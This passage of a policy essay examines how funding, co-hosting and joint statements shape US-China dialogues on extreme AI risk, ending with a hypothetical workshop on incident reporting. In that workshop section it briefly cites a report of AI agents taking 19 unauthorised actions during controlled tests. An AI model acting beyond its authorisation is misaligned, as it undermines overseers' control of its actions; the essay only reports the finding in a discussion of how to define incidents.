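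The London demands would not affect the two countries equally. The signatories think delays matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. The signatories also want developers to give "validated defenders" early access to powerful models, so that the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Most of these developers are American, and it is unclear whether a Chinese bank or power company would qualify. Anthropic's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos suggests it might not. Still, each country would have to give something up, so the demands are closer to impartial than many proposals for a pause.

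About a month after the London meeting, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The timing is consistent with the meeting having influenced him, but nobody has identified who passed the ideas on, no official has confirmed the link, and the newest models had made the danger fairly obvious. In August OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that asked governments for some of the same things, including shared threat intelligence, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026). Judging by MLex's summary, the companies did not ask for delayed releases or a legal compact. Still, the developers' support makes it hard to dismiss the other demands as the work of campaigners.

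### What a joint statement gains and costs

In the trust game, two sides that both want restraint may still race because neither knows what the other thinks. A private conversation can inform the thirty people in the room, while a public statement also reaches everyone else, including officials who will never see a confidential briefing. In 2023 Yao and Zhang, both senior figures at Tsinghua, joined Western colleagues in writing that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Their signatures give people in Washington public evidence that some serious Chinese scientists worry about this risk.

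The signatures are much weaker evidence of how common the worry is, because organisers mostly invite people who already have it, as the 2023 guide recommends. They are also weak evidence about the Chinese government. Signing would be more convincing if it could end a scientist's career, but the officials who welcomed the Beijing statement presumably made it safe to sign.

A shared text can also hide a disagreement. The London signatories wrote in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which is probably a mistake. The difference between the two definitions of "non-state actor" could matter more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers people or groups that act without a government's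 authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a ministry could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping publicly mentioned losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. The scientists had been warning of this since 2023, but it is similarly uncertain whether the speech was a success for them. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that the Communist Party may be using a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

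The main drawback of a joint statement is its effect on discussion before anyone signs it. Samm Sacks values her closed meetings partly because participants "don't feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public". This is one participant's impression, and she does not compare her meetings with IDAIS. Scientists who have to sign a text by the end of a weekend may keep quiet about doubts that would delay the drafting, or spend their time defending wording that their employers need. People can apparently attend IDAIS without signing. Zhou Bowen took part in the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not listed among the signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

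Signatories also lose control over how others use their names. Campaigners for an international agreement on red lines have already cited the IDAIS scientists in support. Once a dialogue has published its demands, the convener can no longer claim to be neutral on them, even if it has never taken money from a campaign.

### Publications that ask for less

The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that Singapore's government brought together more than 100 experts from eleven countries in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical research. Singapore AISI describes the 2026 edition of these priorities as "not a policy document" and says contributors took part in a personal capacity. The listed contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry,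 but nobody who worked for the American government.

Campaigners were also closely involved. Tegmark sat on the steering committee with Yao, Xue and Zhou, and employees of the Future of Life Institute helped to write the report and run the secretariat. In the earlier classification this is a staff tie, and a fairly strong one. The Chinese companies and CAICT took part anyway, perhaps because having a government as host reassured them or because they saw no risk in a list of research topics. The case counts against the idea that such a tie is enough to make Chinese institutions refuse. The report also contains some policy, since its summary calls for "robust standards and policy frameworks" to accompany the science.

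The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave them only technical feedback. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. The report came out in February 2026, and in April Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed a call for a legal compact. They evidently consider such advocacy compatible with their work on the report, though a reader who dislikes the call may trust the report less.

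Organisers can also publish recommendations without asking participants to sign them. After more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, the conference secretariat adopted a set of principles in its own name (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, 2026). The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists red lines from a workshop and notes that they had "notable support" but not full consensus. Both methods reduce the pressure to agree, but they lose much of a joint statement's value because readers cannot tell who supported which point.

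Some dialogues publish no text. Within days of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop in the city on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, and Concordia AI gives the workshop's title, its hosts and the regions participants came from, but not what they said. One of the Oxford groups, the Oxford China Policy Lab, received money from the Future of Life Institute in 2023. It is unclear whether the Tsinghua centres knew about the funding, but it did not prevent the meeting.

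### Safeguards

A convener can adopt several rules to put some distance between a dialogue and a campaign. Nobody has compared AI dialogues with and without such rules, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

**Disclosing funders** lets participants judge the convener before they commit, so they don't first learn about a donor from a hostile newspaper. Panofsky's Chinese listeners asked about his budget first, and some came back after he answered. Disclosure is easy, but it gives critics something to quote. The Packard Foundation lists its 2026 grant for IDAIS under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Few Americans would notice that heading, but a Chinese official may be more suspicious of a foreign foundation that promotes democracy than of one concerned about AI.

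Disclosing funding does not reduce the donor's influence, so some organisations refuse money from certain sources. IAPS, for example, takes none from for-profit companies. That rule excludes money from AI developers but not from philanthropists who campaign.

A convener that offends a funder loses a quarter of its income if it has four equal funders, and all of it if it has only one. But this protection depends on the funders wanting different things. Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose money accounts for most of the known grants for IDAIS, are both concerned about extreme risks from AI and might well object to the same decision. Having several funders also takes more of the convener's time, because each expects its own application and reports and may try to steer the agenda. Varied funding is easier to arrange at the start. Eaton's prominence, for example, made it harder for Pugwash to raise money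 elsewhere. Longer grants also help. Packard's two grants were for 12 months each, which leaves little time before the convener has to think about renewal.

**Having both Chinese and Western co-hosts** mainly protects a dialogue's impartiality. Each host can object to an agenda that favours the other side and vouch for the meeting to its own government. The 14 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are the best evidence that this works. IDAIS had Chinese co-hosts for its two meetings in China but not for those in England and Italy, although Yao and Zhang are founders of the series. Co-hosting does not make a dialogue strictly neutral, because both hosts can hold the same opinion about AI policy. It also makes a meeting easier to stop, since either government can put pressure on its own institution.

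Small organisations find it harder to separate the staff who run a dialogue from those who campaign. The Safe AI Forum organises IDAIS, does research on AI governance and advises non-profits that share its aims, according to its *Our mission*. Its team remains in close contact with FAR.AI, its former parent, because their missions overlap (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). The Forum's employees also sign the IDAIS statements. Four signed in Venice, as did the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

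Organisers could easily stop signing the statements themselves. A guest may find it awkward to reject a text that his hosts have already endorsed, and four more signatures from organisers add almost nothing to those of Hinton and Yao. Keeping the same person from both inviting Chinese scientists and lobbying politicians would be harder, because the contacts from each job are useful in the other. The Singapore case suggests that participants may not mind shared staff much, at least when the demands in the resulting document are modest.

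**Signing in a personal capacity** lets someone express an opinion without committing an employer, but readers still look at job titles. The Shanghai statement lists two CAICT employees with their positions, and many people will assume that the industry ministry had no objection. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, is listed without a title. This protects her only slightly, since everyone in the field knows who she is, and a less famous person's signature would lose much of its weight without a title.

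A neutral chair, perhaps from Singapore or Switzerland, can stop a funder's favourite subject from crowding out the others. Kydd's doubts about indifferent mediators do not apply here, since a chair does not have to vouch for either side. A neutral chair is hard to find, because people who know enough about advanced AI to lead a discussion usually have opinions about it. Bengio clearly does, yet he chairs a report that makes no specific recommendations. Conveners will probably find it easier to agree on limits to what a group may publish than to find an expert without views.

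### A workshop on reporting AI incidents

Suppose a convener invites twelve Chinese and twelve Western experts to design a common form for reporting AI incidents, and its main funder also campaigns for an international pause. The subject should be acceptable to both governments, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The problem is the funder's campaign, because a push by American AI companies for a global agreement to slow down "did not go over well in China", KPBS reported that same month.

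The funder would also have an interest in how the experts define an incident, which they must decide first. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites a British government institute that reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests, none of which caused any known harm. Those tests produced 19 incidents if any unauthorised action counts, but no known incidents if harm is required, and the higher count is much more useful to a campaign. Engineers have their own good reasons to record near misses, so the wider definition may well be right. But participants who chose it and later learned who had paid for the workshop would wonder whether someone had steered them.

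The convener could take all its funding from the campaigner without disclosing it. It could do the same but name the campaigner in the invitation. Or it could limit the campaigner to 40% of the budget, find other funders who take no position on a pause or oppose one, disclose them all, and ask a Chinese and an American university to co-host the workshop. The reactions below are guesses based on Pugwash, Panofsky's meetings and the Sanders panel.

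| Audience | Undisclosed sole funding | Disclosed sole funding | Mixed funding with co-hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese participants | Candid until they find out, then unlikely to return | Some decline, others come but speak cautiously | Can ask a host they know about the funders |
| Western participants | Feel deceived if they find out, and have to explain themselves at home | Those close to government may stay away | Mostly comfortable |
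| Chinese government | May find out before the participants do, and suspect a foreign campaign | Can refuse permission in advance | Deals with a university it already supervises |
| US government | Pays little attention until somebody exposes the funder | May ignore the results if it dislikes the campaign | More willing to look at the form, but wary of the Chinese host |
| Critics in Congress | Can attack both the money and the secrecy | Can quote the funder's name | Have less to say about the funder and more about the Chinese university |

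Keeping funding undisclosed works best until someone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, it is 41% over five years, and the yearly chance may be higher for a donor that publishes its grants. Discovery would probably do more damage than the tie itself, because participants rely on the convener to be honest about things they cannot check and would learn that it had concealed something important.

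If a dialogue has a single funder and discloses it, nobody can complain of deception, but the people who decline to take part may be the ones with the best access to government. The organisers of Pugwash found this before the Moscow conference.

Mixed funding with co-hosts is probably the best design for the participants and for Beijing, but it does much less to protect the workshop from Congress. Judging by the reaction to the Sanders panel, critics would object more to a Chinese university among the hosts than to the funder. A convener who fears Congress more than the Chinese ministries might therefore prefer an American host with Chinese guests, even though permission for those guests to attend will be harder to get.

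The convener may also be unable to find other funders in time. It could then ask the campaigner for several years' funding in advance, keep the campaigner's staff out of the room and give the campaigner no say over the form. It could also promise in the invitation that the workshop will publish the form and take no position on a pause. The campaigner could still quote the form in its next appeal, and the convener could do little except point to the invitation.
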